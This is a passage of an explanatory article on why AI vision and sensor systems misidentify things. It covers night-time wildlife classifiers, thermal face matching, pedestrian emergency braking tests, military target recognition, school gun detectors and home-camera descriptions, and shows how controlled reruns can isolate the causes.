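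The drop at night also depended on the detector. FCOS with ResNet-50 lost 3.4 points, while YOLOv5m scored slightly higher at night than by day. YOLOv5m reached at least 97.7 for every species at night, including sable, Siberian weasel and yellow-throated marten, which have similar bodies. The pictures must have contained enough information to separate these species even without colour.

The lowest scores for individual species seem to depend more on the number of training pictures than on colour. YOLOv5m's worst species by day was the sable (94.2), which had 152 daytime training pictures and 331 night ones. The worst species at night for Cascade R-CNN and the larger FCOS was the dog (88.2 and 87.4), which had 94 night training pictures and 1,056 daytime ones. The number of pictures doesn't explain everything, since Cascade R-CNN apparently scored better on cows, which had only 80 night training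 pictures but are much larger.

All these scores may be too high because the pictures are video frames, and near-identical frames of one animal could have ended up in both the training and test sets. The jointly trained YOLOv5m identified the right species in 89.6% of 725 whole videos.

Missing colour is more likely to matter in *Comparing fine-grained and coarse-grained object detection for ecology* (Tam and Kay, 2024), which studied kangaroos in the Australian desert. Red kangaroos, western grey kangaroos and euros differ in fur colour, body size and ear size, but the night pictures are all black and white. Tam and Kay's detector correctly classified only 17% of the pictures of euros, and labelled about a third of them as red kangaroos.

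Tam and Kay report an average precision of 89.7 for red kangaroos, 55.5 for western greys and 9.7 for euros. Merging the three species into a single class of large native mammals raised it to 96.8. Missing colour is only one possible cause of the lower scores for separate species, because Tam and Kay had few pictures of euros and don't give separate results for day and night. A survey could use the merged class only at night and keep the species names for pictures that record fur colour.

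### What else changes after dark

The mix of species can lower a classifier's accuracy at night even if darkness has no effect on its accuracy for any one species. Suppose it is always right about 95% of deer and 60% of hares. If 90% of the daytime pictures show deer, overall accuracy by day is

0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 60% = 91.5%.

If half the night pictures show hares, overall accuracy at night is 77.5%. Comparing day and night accuracy for each species separately would remove the 14-point fall. The mix of species can differ this much between day and night. In Tan and colleagues' collection, only 20 of the 1,280 hare pictures were taken in daytime, compared with 1,199 of the 1,300 cow pictures.

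Comparing each species separately still leaves several causes mixed together. Besides adding noise, darkness makes motion blur more likely, as Tan and colleagues found with fast-moving badgers and martens. An animal that grazes by day may lie down at night or pass closer to the camera. *Is conservation AI ready?*, a study of species identification in Colombia, lists infrared lighting, background, camera placement and posture among the factors that can change independently of the species.

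Researchers could separate some of these causes with extra pictures. Greyscale copies of the daytime pictures would show the effect of losing colour alone. Alternating white and infrared flashes at one location would produce colour and infrared pictures of the same species at the same time of night. Beery and colleagues' collection includes pictures taken with both kinds of flash, but by different cameras in different places. The white flash might change which animals return, so researchers would need to check its effect on behaviour separately.

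### Matching faces from different sensors

Face matching avoids some of these problems, because researchers can photograph the same people with several cameras. A network converts each face into a list of numbers, and the system treats two pictures as showing the same person if their lists are similar enough. At night, the new picture may be near infrared or thermal, while the picture on file is usually a colour photograph.

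Researchers measure face-matching accuracy in two main ways. Rank-1 accuracy is the share of searches in which the right person is the top result. The verification rate is the share of genuine pairs that the system accepts when its threshold is set to let through a fixed share of false pairs, such as 1%.

Near infrared causes little difficulty on the standard test, CASIA NIR-VIS 2.0, which contains visible and near-infrared pictures of 725 people with varying poses and expressions. In a comparison in *Mind the Gap* (2026), a system called DVG-Face scored 99.9% on both measures. Systems that match two ordinary photographs have exceeded 99.5% since 2015 on Labeled Faces in the Wild, a common test in which guessing would score 50%. The tests differ too much to rank the sensors, but there is no sign of a large loss of accuracy from near infrared, in which the eyes, eyebrows and shape of the nose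 remain visible.

Thermal images are much harder to match. *Multi-Attribute guided Thermal Face Image Translation based on Latent Diffusion Model* (2025) describes software that converts a thermal face into a photo-like image before matching it. On ARL-VTF, a collection of paired visible and thermal faces, its rank-1 accuracy was 81.8%, and it outperformed the methods it was compared with. Its verification rate was 62.6% when 1% of mismatched pairs were accepted, and 30.5% when 0.1% were accepted.

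With the false match rate set to 1%, a search among 1,000 other people would produce about ten false matches on average. Setting it to 0.1% would reduce that to about one, but the system would reject the right person roughly 70% of the time. The rank-1 figure of 81.8% makes the system look more useful because it counts every search in which the right person is the top match, even if the match is too weak to accept.

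The pattern of heat in a face can change with the weather or exercise. Software that converts a thermal image into a photograph also has to guess the missing markings and colours, and a wrong guess may make the face look like someone else's. To find out how much of the loss in accuracy is avoidable, researchers could match thermal pictures of the same people with each other. A high score would show that heat patterns can identify people, and that the difficulty lies in comparing them with photographs. Researchers can test that comparison further with *VTF900* (2026), a newer collection of visible and thermal images of 900 people's faces.

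*Evaluating Multimodal Large Language Models for Heterogeneous Face Recognition* (2026) tested general-purpose models on near-infrared, short-wave infrared and thermal images of faces, and found that they performed worse than dedicated face-recognition systems.

### Automatic braking for pedestrians

Many cars can brake automatically when their sensors detect a pedestrian. *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025), from the US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, reports that this reduces pedestrian crashes by 27%. But earlier research found no reduction on unlit roads at night.

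Missing colour is unlikely to be the main reason automatic braking works less well at night. *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance* (Kidd and Spivey, 2025) summarises earlier track tests in which cars braked later and less at night with dipped headlights, but about as well as in daytime with full beams. Full beams restored most of the performance without a software change, so the sensors had probably received too little information from the dark scene.

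Kidd and Spivey then tested whether street lighting and clothing would help in the same way. They drove three 2023 models at 40 km/h towards an adult mannequin on a pedestrian crossing. The mannequin wore white clothes, black clothes, or black clothes with either a reflective running jacket or reflective strips on the limbs and joints. The lighting at the crossing was 0, 10 or 20 lux; US highway authorities recommend 20. With two directions of crossing and two extra conditions with full beams, there were 26 combinations and, with repeats, 167 trials.

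The three cars hit the mannequin in 59% of the trials. The Subaru Forester hit it in 2%, the Honda CR-V in 84% and the Mazda CX-5 in 88%. All three had cameras and two also had radar, so at least one of the two cars that usually hit the mannequin had radar, which doesn't depend on light.

The table shows the average percentage by which the Mazda, using dipped headlights, reduced its speed before impact. A reduction of 100% means the car stopped in time.

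| Mannequin's clothing | No street lighting | 10 lux | 20 lux |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 30 | 31 | 84 |
| Black with reflective jacket | 53 | 58 | 62 |
| Black with reflective strips | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The Mazda slowed by about 34% when the mannequin wore white clothing, whatever the lighting. The Honda did not brake for black clothing on the unlit road with dipped headlights, but slowed by 40% with full beams. Under street lighting it braked for black or white clothing, but never for the jacket or the strips. The Subaru stopped in time in every trial except one, in which the mannequin wore the strips.

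The strips are meant to help drivers recognise a walking person. The Mazda detected the same mannequin in plain black, so the strips cannot have removed the information it used, unless their glare hid the rest of the body from the camera. Kidd and Spivey suggest that the software may have treated the strips as separate pieces instead of a human form. This is closer to a cue conflict than a missing cue, since the mannequin was brighter but its pattern was unfamiliar. The Subaru's results suggest that the failure is avoidable, though perhaps only with that car's sensors.

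The test used one car of each model and at most three trials per combination. The mannequin's strips were on black cloth, whereas road workers' strips are usually on fluorescent cloth, which the American Automobile Association (AAA) has since tested. AAA's *Nighttime Safety Improved with Pedestrian Detection* reports that four cars, including a 2025 Toyota Camry and a 2025 Tesla Model 3, approached a crossing pedestrian at 40 km/h by day and at night. Carrier Management (2025) reports that the pedestrian was a robotic dummy in either ordinary clothes or the high-visibility clothing used by roadside assistance workers.

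At night, the cars avoided the dummy in 60% of trials, up from none in AAA's 2019 tests. AASHTO Journal's *AAA* report describes effects of the high-visibility clothing ranging from better avoidance to a complete loss of detection. The improvement since 2019 could come from better cameras, headlights or software, or all three. Repeating the night tests in newer cars with their headlights covered and the same external lighting would at least separate the effect of the headlights from that of the cameras and software.

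## Reported misidentifications and what they can show

In the braking tests, Kidd and Spivey could switch a car to full beams, repeat the run and find out whether it now slowed down. Most public accounts of AI mistakes describe something that happened once and that nobody repeated. Three questions help to decide what such an account can support:

- What kind of images did the system train on?
- Which cue, if any, was missing from the image it got wrong?
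- Did anyone run the same system again with that cue restored?

The training images matter because if they included similar pictures, a sensor shift did not cause the error. The second question matters because a classifier can also fail with every cue present, if one of them points to the wrong class. The rerun shows whether a suspected cause produced the error or was a coincidence, but it has to use the same version of the software, and some systems keep learning from new data. *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023), a National Academies review for the US Air Force, reports that this continued learning makes testing especially difficult.

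Good answers to all three questions would show that the cue affected one system's result. Judging whether the error was avoidable also requires knowing whether a person or another classifier can identify the same picture correctly.

### An Air Force test that changed three things at once

In 2021, Major General Daniel Simpson of the US Air Force described a test of an experimental target-recognition program. *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* reports that the program performed well when it had to find one surface-to-surface missile in data from a sensor that viewed the target at a slant. It then had to find several missiles in data from another sensor, which viewed them from almost directly overhead. Simpson put its accuracy on the second task at "maybe about 25 percent", while its confidence was 90%.

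A missing cue could produce such a gap, as it does for the colour-based fox classifier at night, but so could other things. Two sensors, two angles and two numbers of missiles make eight possible combinations, and Simpson described only two of them. The new angle or the new sensor could account for the whole loss, or the two might cause it only in combination. Changing one condition at a time would take three more tests and might reveal a single main cause. Finding out how the conditions interact would require testing all six remaining combinations.

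The number of missiles could lower the score even if the program recognised each missile equally well. Suppose it finds any one missile 71% of the time, its errors are independent, and an image counts as correct only if it finds every missile. Accuracy is then 71% for images with one missile and

0.71⁴ = 25%

for images with four. Simpson's figure is also hard to interpret without knowing the task. If the program had to choose among four equally common types of target, 25% is no better than guessing. If it had to find small objects in a large scene, guessing would almost never succeed.

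Simpson blamed the training data, not the algorithm. Missy Cummings, an engineer and former Navy pilot, described the same weakness more generally. She said that a program trained mostly on one kind of sensor data from one viewpoint may fail on other kinds of data or other viewpoints. If that was the problem here, a program trained on data from the overhead sensor would do much better on it. Such data may be hard to get, since photographs of Chinese or Russian missiles from many angles are much scarcer than photographs of pedestrians. Developers therefore often generate artificial training images, but these may lack the cues that a real sensor would record.

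### Project Maven and the snow

Project Maven, which the US military began in 2017, uses AI to find objects in drone video, satellite pictures and other data. York (2024), in the Kyiv Independent, cites Bloomberg figures on how accurately it identifies tanks. Soldiers were right 84% of the time and Maven about 60%, but Maven's accuracy fell to 30% in snow.

Maven kept about half of its accuracy in snow, but there is no figure for soldiers' accuracy on the same images. If their accuracy also halved, from 84% to 42%, the snowy images probably contained much less information. If it fell only to 80%, a better classifier could have avoided most of Maven's loss of accuracy.

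Snow could remove several cues by covering a tank's paint and markings and softening the outline of its hull. It also changes the background, so a classifier that had learned to look for dark vehicles on pale ground, or pale ones on dark ground, could fail even if every detail of the tank were still visible. In a thermal image, however, a tank with a warm engine may stand out more clearly against snow than against sun-heated soil. Bloomberg's comparison covered several types of imagery, so a useful rerun would report results separately for each sensor and compare images of the same tanks in the same positions before and after a snowfall.

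*How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026) reviews the journalist Katrina Manson's history of the project. In Somalia, where the military first used the software, more than half of its detections were wrong. The software also once detected a person hiding in bushes whom none of the human screeners had noticed.

That early figure is the share of detections that were wrong, while the later 60% appears to be the share of tanks that the software identified, so the two are not comparable. Both can be true of the same system. If it finds 60 of 100 tanks and also marks 90 other objects as tanks, it has identified 60% of the tanks, but 60% of its 150 detections are wrong.

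These figures are old, and the military has had years to replace the models they describe. NATO acquired its own version of Maven's main software in 2025, and the US military reportedly used the software in the first half of 2026 in its war against Iran and in capturing Venezuela's president. Wider use does not show that the software has become more accurate, and outsiders have trouble checking its accuracy because the project has been exempt for years from reporters' freedom-of-information requests. Human review is a limited safeguard if it is hurried, and one officer told Manson of approving the algorithm's conclusions in quick succession.

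### Radar and infrared tests that change less at a time

Radar research makes the effect of a change of viewpoint easier to isolate. The National Academies list MSTAR, a US military programme, among the projects that led to standard data and test procedures for recognising targets. Many researchers train a classifier on MSTAR images of vehicles taken with the radar pointing down at 17 degrees, then test it on images taken at 15 degrees. A harder test uses images taken at 30 degrees. Because the type of sensor stays the same, the angle is a much more plausible cause of any extra loss of accuracy than it was in the Air Force test.

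The geometry also suggests which cue to examine. A vehicle blocks the radar pulse and leaves a dark shadow behind it. On flat ground, the length of the shadow is

height of the vehicle / tan(angle).

A vehicle 2.3 metres high casts a shadow 7.5 metres long at 17 degrees, 8.6 metres at 15 degrees and 4.0 metres at 30 degrees. A classifier that recognised vehicles partly by the length of their shadows could pass the usual test and fail the harder one. The shadow would still be there, so training at several angles might prevent the failure. At 80 degrees, close to the overhead view that Simpson described, the shadow would be only 0.4 metres long, barely more than the smallest detail in MSTAR's pictures, so most of the information in the shadow would be lost.

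For infrared, the experiment in which Ermachenkova and colleagues added negatives to their training photographs answers the three questions better than either military report. They retrained the system rather than rerunning the same one with a cue restored, but they changed one thing at a time.

The tests used everyday objects such as people and cars, so the gain in accuracy may be different for tanks. A tank's pattern of heat changes after its engine has run or its gun has fired, and its crew may be trying to hide it. A comparable test could train a classifier on images of tanks with warm engines and test it on the same tanks with cold engines, keeping the camera, distance and angle unchanged.

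### A crisp packet mistaken for a gun

Gun-detection software looks for weapons in video from ordinary security cameras. Matthews (2026) explains in *What is Omnilalert?* that the software from Omnilert, a Virginia company, sends likely detections to the company's reviewers, who can forward them to a school's safety staff.

On 20 October 2025, a gun-detection system flagged a student who was holding a packet of crisps outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland. According to the timeline in Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025), the alert went out at 7:04 p.m., and district safety staff and a police representative had cancelled it by 7:06. At 7:17 the principal reported the alert to the school's police officer, who called the local precinct. Police arrived at 7:23, pointed guns at a group of teenagers and detained four of them,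 but found no weapon.

Investigators from the state's office of the inspector general for education concluded that the packet alone had not triggered the alert, The Baltimore Banner reported. The student's hand was near his hip, and the packet stuck out slightly beyond his fingers at an angle. Matthews adds that the packet's reflective surface played a part. All these cues were present and happened to resemble those of a gun, so the investigation does not support an explanation based on a missing cue.

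Missing colour could still have contributed. The alert came about 40 minutes after sunset, when a camera with a night mode might have switched to near infrared and lost the packet's printed colours. Checking this would require the camera's settings from that evening, then a rerun in daylight with the same packet, pose and software.

IBTimes UK's *AI Flags Bag of Doritos as Gun* reports that, according to the students' legal complaint, the officials who cancelled the alert recognised the object as a bag of crisps. If so, the images probably contained enough information for the software to have identified it correctly. However, Omnilert's reviewers had approved the same alert moments earlier, and the officials may have had longer to look, watched more of the video or known that football practice had just finished.

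#### What a confidence of 90% means when guns are rare

The students also allege that the software gave a 90% probability that a gun was present. A score calibrated on the training images can still be far too high in a school, simply because guns are rarer there.

Suppose that half of the training images showed guns, and that a certain combination of pose and reflection was nine times as common in those images as in the others. The odds that an image with this combination shows a gun are then 9 to 1, which is 90%. Now suppose that only one in 10,000 objects that students hold in front of a school's cameras is a gun. The odds become

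9 × (1 / 9,999) = 0.0009,

or a probability of about 0.09%. No cue has changed or disappeared. These proportions are invented, and Omnilert may correct its scores for the rarity of guns, but the example shows why a confident false alarm is weak evidence of a missing cue.

#### What the operators said

Omnilert first said that the image closely resembled a gun and that the system "operated as designed", according to CBS News' *Baltimore County students sue over AI system*. The superintendent at the time also defended the software because it was meant to raise an alert for people to check.

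After the four students sued in November 2026, Omnilert apologised for what they had gone through. In a statement in WMAR-2 News' *Students sue Baltimore County schools, police*, it added that it sends anything that could be a firearm for review because missing a real gun would be the worst outcome, and said a cancelled alert must stay cancelled. The school district and the police declined to comment on the lawsuit, and no court has yet ruled on the students' claims.

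The principal told investigators that the cancellation went unnoticed until later. The inspector general found that enlarging the image on a phone could make a user miss the cancellation message. A better classifier might not have raised the alert, but even with the same classifier, better messages and procedures could have prevented the armed response.

### A clarinet that passed the human check

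A middle school in Oviedo, Florida, went into lockdown after software from another company, ZeroEyes, flagged a student's clarinet as a gun. Jacobs reports in *A Florida school went into lockdown after AI flagged a clarinet* that the software was trained on images of more than 100 types of firearm. This only partly answers the question about training, because the training images of harmless objects matter as much. If few of them showed people carrying instruments, a long dark tube held in both hands might have been enough for the software to report a rifle.

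ZeroEyes has analysts confirm each detection before it alerts a school, and in this case they failed to stop the alarm. Their mistake is poor evidence that the picture lacked the information needed to identify the clarinet, because they made it so quickly. Undark's *As More Schools Turn to AI Weapons Detection, Questions Persist* (2026) describes a process that reportedly takes less than five seconds from capturing an image to sending officers. A fairer check would give people unlimited time with the same frame, mixed with frames of real guns in similar poses.

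The school's principal asked parents to talk to their children about the danger of pretending to have a weapon. This suggests that the student was holding the clarinet like a gun. If so, pose was again a misleading cue. The school district called the system an effective deterrent but gave no figures for confirmed threats or false alarms.

### Brake lights, raccoons and home cameras

Several home-security companies now use AI to describe what a camera records. *Are Those Brake Lights or a House on Fire?*, a 2026 article in Hindustan Times by the Wall Street Journal's Scott Calvert, describes a woman in Houston who received a message from her Wyze camera that a neighbour's house was on fire. The video showed the red brake lights of the neighbour's car in the dark.

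Colour was present in that picture and probably caused the mistake. The missing cue was most likely the outline of the car, which would have explained the red glow. Because the false fire alarms kept recurring, this case would be unusually easy to investigate. Someone could leave the car in the same place with its brake lights on and light up the bodywork with a lamp. If the software's description changed from a fire to a car, the outline was probably the cue it had lacked. If converting the original video to greyscale made the alarm disappear, the alarm had depended on the red light.

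On Long Island, a Ring camera reported a "dark-colored bear" that turned out to be a plump raccoon. Here the missing cue could be absolute size, which a single camera does not record. A raccoon 60 centimetres long at a distance of 3 metres spans the same angle as a bear 1.8 metres long at 9 metres, because

0.6 / 3 = 1.8 / 9 = 0.2.

A classifier can use the surroundings to estimate a missing distance. The animal was reportedly on a paved area, so a classifier that had learned the usual size of paving slabs or doorsteps could have used them for scale. A camera that measures distance directly would be a better test because it would supply the missing distance without changing the animal's appearance.

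Wyze responded that its descriptions are usually accurate and that users' corrections are improving them. It added that there are billions of unusual situations to learn. Ring acknowledged that descriptions may occasionally be imprecise, and it also uses customers' feedback to refine its model. These updates may fix some of the errors, but a rerun a few months later could therefore test a different model.

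### A picture of flames and a real source of heat

At about midday on 19 November 2026, a water cannon on the ceiling of a food court at the Wanlong ski resort in Hebei, China, sprayed a barbecue stall. The water hit an illuminated sign with a picture of flames on it. A video of the incident spread quickly, and Asianet Newsable reported that an AI system had mistaken the picture for a fire.

The resort denied this. Its staff told the Hong Kong newspaper am730 that the system had detected heat from a charcoal grill behind the sign. According to another Hong Kong outlet, HK01, the equipment detects infrared heat and has no image recognition. The sign was just in the path of the water. The Greek newspaper Ta Nea reported a customer's account that the spraying began shortly after the stall started grilling a lamb skewer, which fits the resort's explanation.

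HuffPost Greece reports instead that heat sensors first detected the grill, and an AI camera then searched for the fire and selected the sign. If the resort repeated the event with small changes, the result would depend on which explanation is correct.

| Test | Heat sensor only | Heat sensor, then camera | Camera only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grill cold, sign visible | No water | No water | Water hits the sign |
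| Grill lit, sign removed | Water aimed at the grill | Depends on what the camera finds | No water |
| Grill lit, sign moved to one side | Water aimed at the grill | Water follows the sign | Water follows the sign |

The resort's staff moved the grill to prevent another false alarm. If the cannon has stayed off since then with the sign still in view, that is evidence against the camera-only explanation, but either of the other two could still be right. Moving the sign while keeping the grill lit in its old position would distinguish between them.

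The viral version is still useful as a hypothetical case of information loss. If the system had only a visible-light camera and judged one still image at a time, a good enough picture of a fire could produce the same pixel values as a real fire, and no classifier could label both correctly. A temperature reading would easily distinguish them, because burning charcoal is hundreds of degrees hotter than an illuminated sign, but a visible-light camera does not record temperature.

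How much information is lost depends on what else the system receives. With video, it could tell real flames from printed ones because real flames flicker, although a film of a fire playing on a screen would flicker too. A system with a fixed camera could also learn that the same flames appear in the same place every day, so it might avoid mistaking a familiar sign for a fire even without a heat sensor.

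Adding temperature data would create a different problem, because a grill and a dangerous fire are both hot and temperature alone may not distinguish them. According to the resort, its system failed because it could use heat to tell a fire from a picture of one, but had too little information to tell cooking from an emergency. A classifier for a food court might need a camera, a heat sensor and the location of each grill.

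### Arrests after a face match

Wrongful arrests after face matching can involve a poor image, a software error and bad police work, often all in the same case. Police arrested Angela Lipps, a grandmother in Tennessee, after face-recognition software wrongly linked her to fraud in North Dakota, a state she had never visited. Lungu and Johnson, who study technology and public administration at the University of Virginia, write that she spent five months in jail before her release in December 2025.

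Each possible cause needs a different check:

- To test the image, investigators could search again with a clearer picture of the real offender from the same angle. If the false match disappeared, poor image quality probably contributed to it.
- To test the software, they could repeat the original search with other systems. If these ranked the innocent person much lower, the first system had probably missed information in the image.
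- To assess the police, they would need to know what officers did after the match. Evidence of where Lipps was at the time of the fraud could have raised doubts about the match, however it arose.

Searching for a face also differs from ordinary classification because the right person may not be in the database. Software that always returns the closest faces will then suggest only innocent people, even if it measures similarity well. Matching images from different kinds of sensor adds the difficulties already described for thermal faces, but Lungu and Johnson's account does not establish that this happened to Lipps.

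In another case, the ACLU of Minnesota, a civil-liberties group, sued the city of Bloomington and others on behalf of Kylese Perryman, whom police had arrested after a face match. The group's director said a basic investigation would have shown that Perryman was nowhere near the crimes. This claim is about police conduct and could be true whether or not the photograph given to the software was blurred or lacked colour.

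### Why incident reports give no error rate

A report of a false alarm supplies one of the four numbers needed to judge a detector. The others are the correct alerts, the missed cases and the harmless cases that the detector correctly ignored. Two common measures use different parts of this set:

share of alerts that are correct = correct alerts / (correct alerts + false alarms)

share of cases found = correct alerts / (correct alerts + missed cases)

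Suppose that two gun detectors each encounter ten visible guns in a year and raise 1,000 false alarms.

| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| Guns found | 9 | 1 |
| Guns missed | 1 | 9 |
| False alarms | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Share of alerts that are correct | 0.9% | 0.1% |
| Share of guns found | 90% | 10% |

One detector finds nine times as many guns as the other, but news coverage of their false alarms could be identical. Fewer than 1% of the alerts from either detector are correct.

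Baltimore County has released more figures than most operators, but not enough to complete the table. Matthews reports that Omnilert's monitoring system filtered out 96% of the objects that its software initially flagged. Of the alerts that reached the district between November 2023 and November 2025, fewer than 1% required anyone to notify the police. At those rates, about 400 of every 10,000 initial detections would reach the district, and fewer than four would require anyone to notify the police.

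In their lawsuit, the students count the remaining alerts, more than 99% of those forwarded, as false positives. Matthews points out that some of them involved replica guns or objects that deserved a closer look. A detector that flags a realistic toy gun has recognised the shape correctly, even if the police aren't needed. The number of guns the software missed would remain unknown however the court defined a false alarm.

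The same number can also sound large or small depending on the denominator. The students' lawyer told WMAR-2 News that the county has 12 false positives a day. That is one every two weeks for each of its 165 schools. Per camera, it is one every 19 months if there are 7,000 cameras, as the district reports, or one every 26 months if there are 9,500, as the inspector general's report says.

Correct alerts reported on their own are no more informative. ZeroEyes told Undark that it had identified more than 1,000 real and fake guns. That could be 1,000 out of 1,100 or out of 10,000, with any number of false alarms. Carder (2026), in *Can AI Technology Really Stop School Violence Before It Happens?*, mentions a school district where an AI system identified six real firearms. This shows that such systems can find guns in practice, but not how often they do.

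Missed cases are the hardest to count, because a gun that nobody notices produces no alert and perhaps no record, and usually only a disaster reveals one. In January 2025, a student at Antioch High School in Nashville shot and killed another student while Omnilert's software was running. The software raised no alarm before the shots. Omnilert told Undark that the gun was not in view of any camera running the software. SecurityInfoWatch's *Legal Brief* reports a slightly different explanation from the company, that the gunman was too far from the cameras for an accurate reading.

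If no camera recorded the gun, no classifier could have detected it. If the gun appeared in the video but was too small, a sharper camera or perhaps a better classifier might have helped. If it was in view of a camera that was not running the software, the fault lay in how the school had set up the system. A student injured in the shooting sued Omnilert and the installer in May 2026, alleging that the company had not properly disclosed the limits set by camera placement, distance and lighting. Those claims are also unproven.

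The number of descriptions home cameras send matters for the same reason. Ring and its sister brand Blink have more than 100 million active devices but have not disclosed how many customers use the AI. If a million cameras each sent ten descriptions a day and one in 100,000 was absurd, there would be 100 absurd descriptions every day. If one in 100 was absurd, there would be 100,000. A journalist could easily find a dozen funny examples in either case.

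Controlled trials can supply the missing error rates. A school district could have staff carry replica guns past its cameras when no students are present, at different distances and in different light, and count how many the software misses. Even if it missed none in 100 independent trials, the true miss rate could still be as high as about 3%, at 95% confidence. Staff could then measure false alarms by repeating the trials with phones, umbrellas and clarinets held in the same poses. Running both sets by day and by night, and recording whether the camera was in colour or infrared mode, would begin to show whether a missing cue caused the errors.
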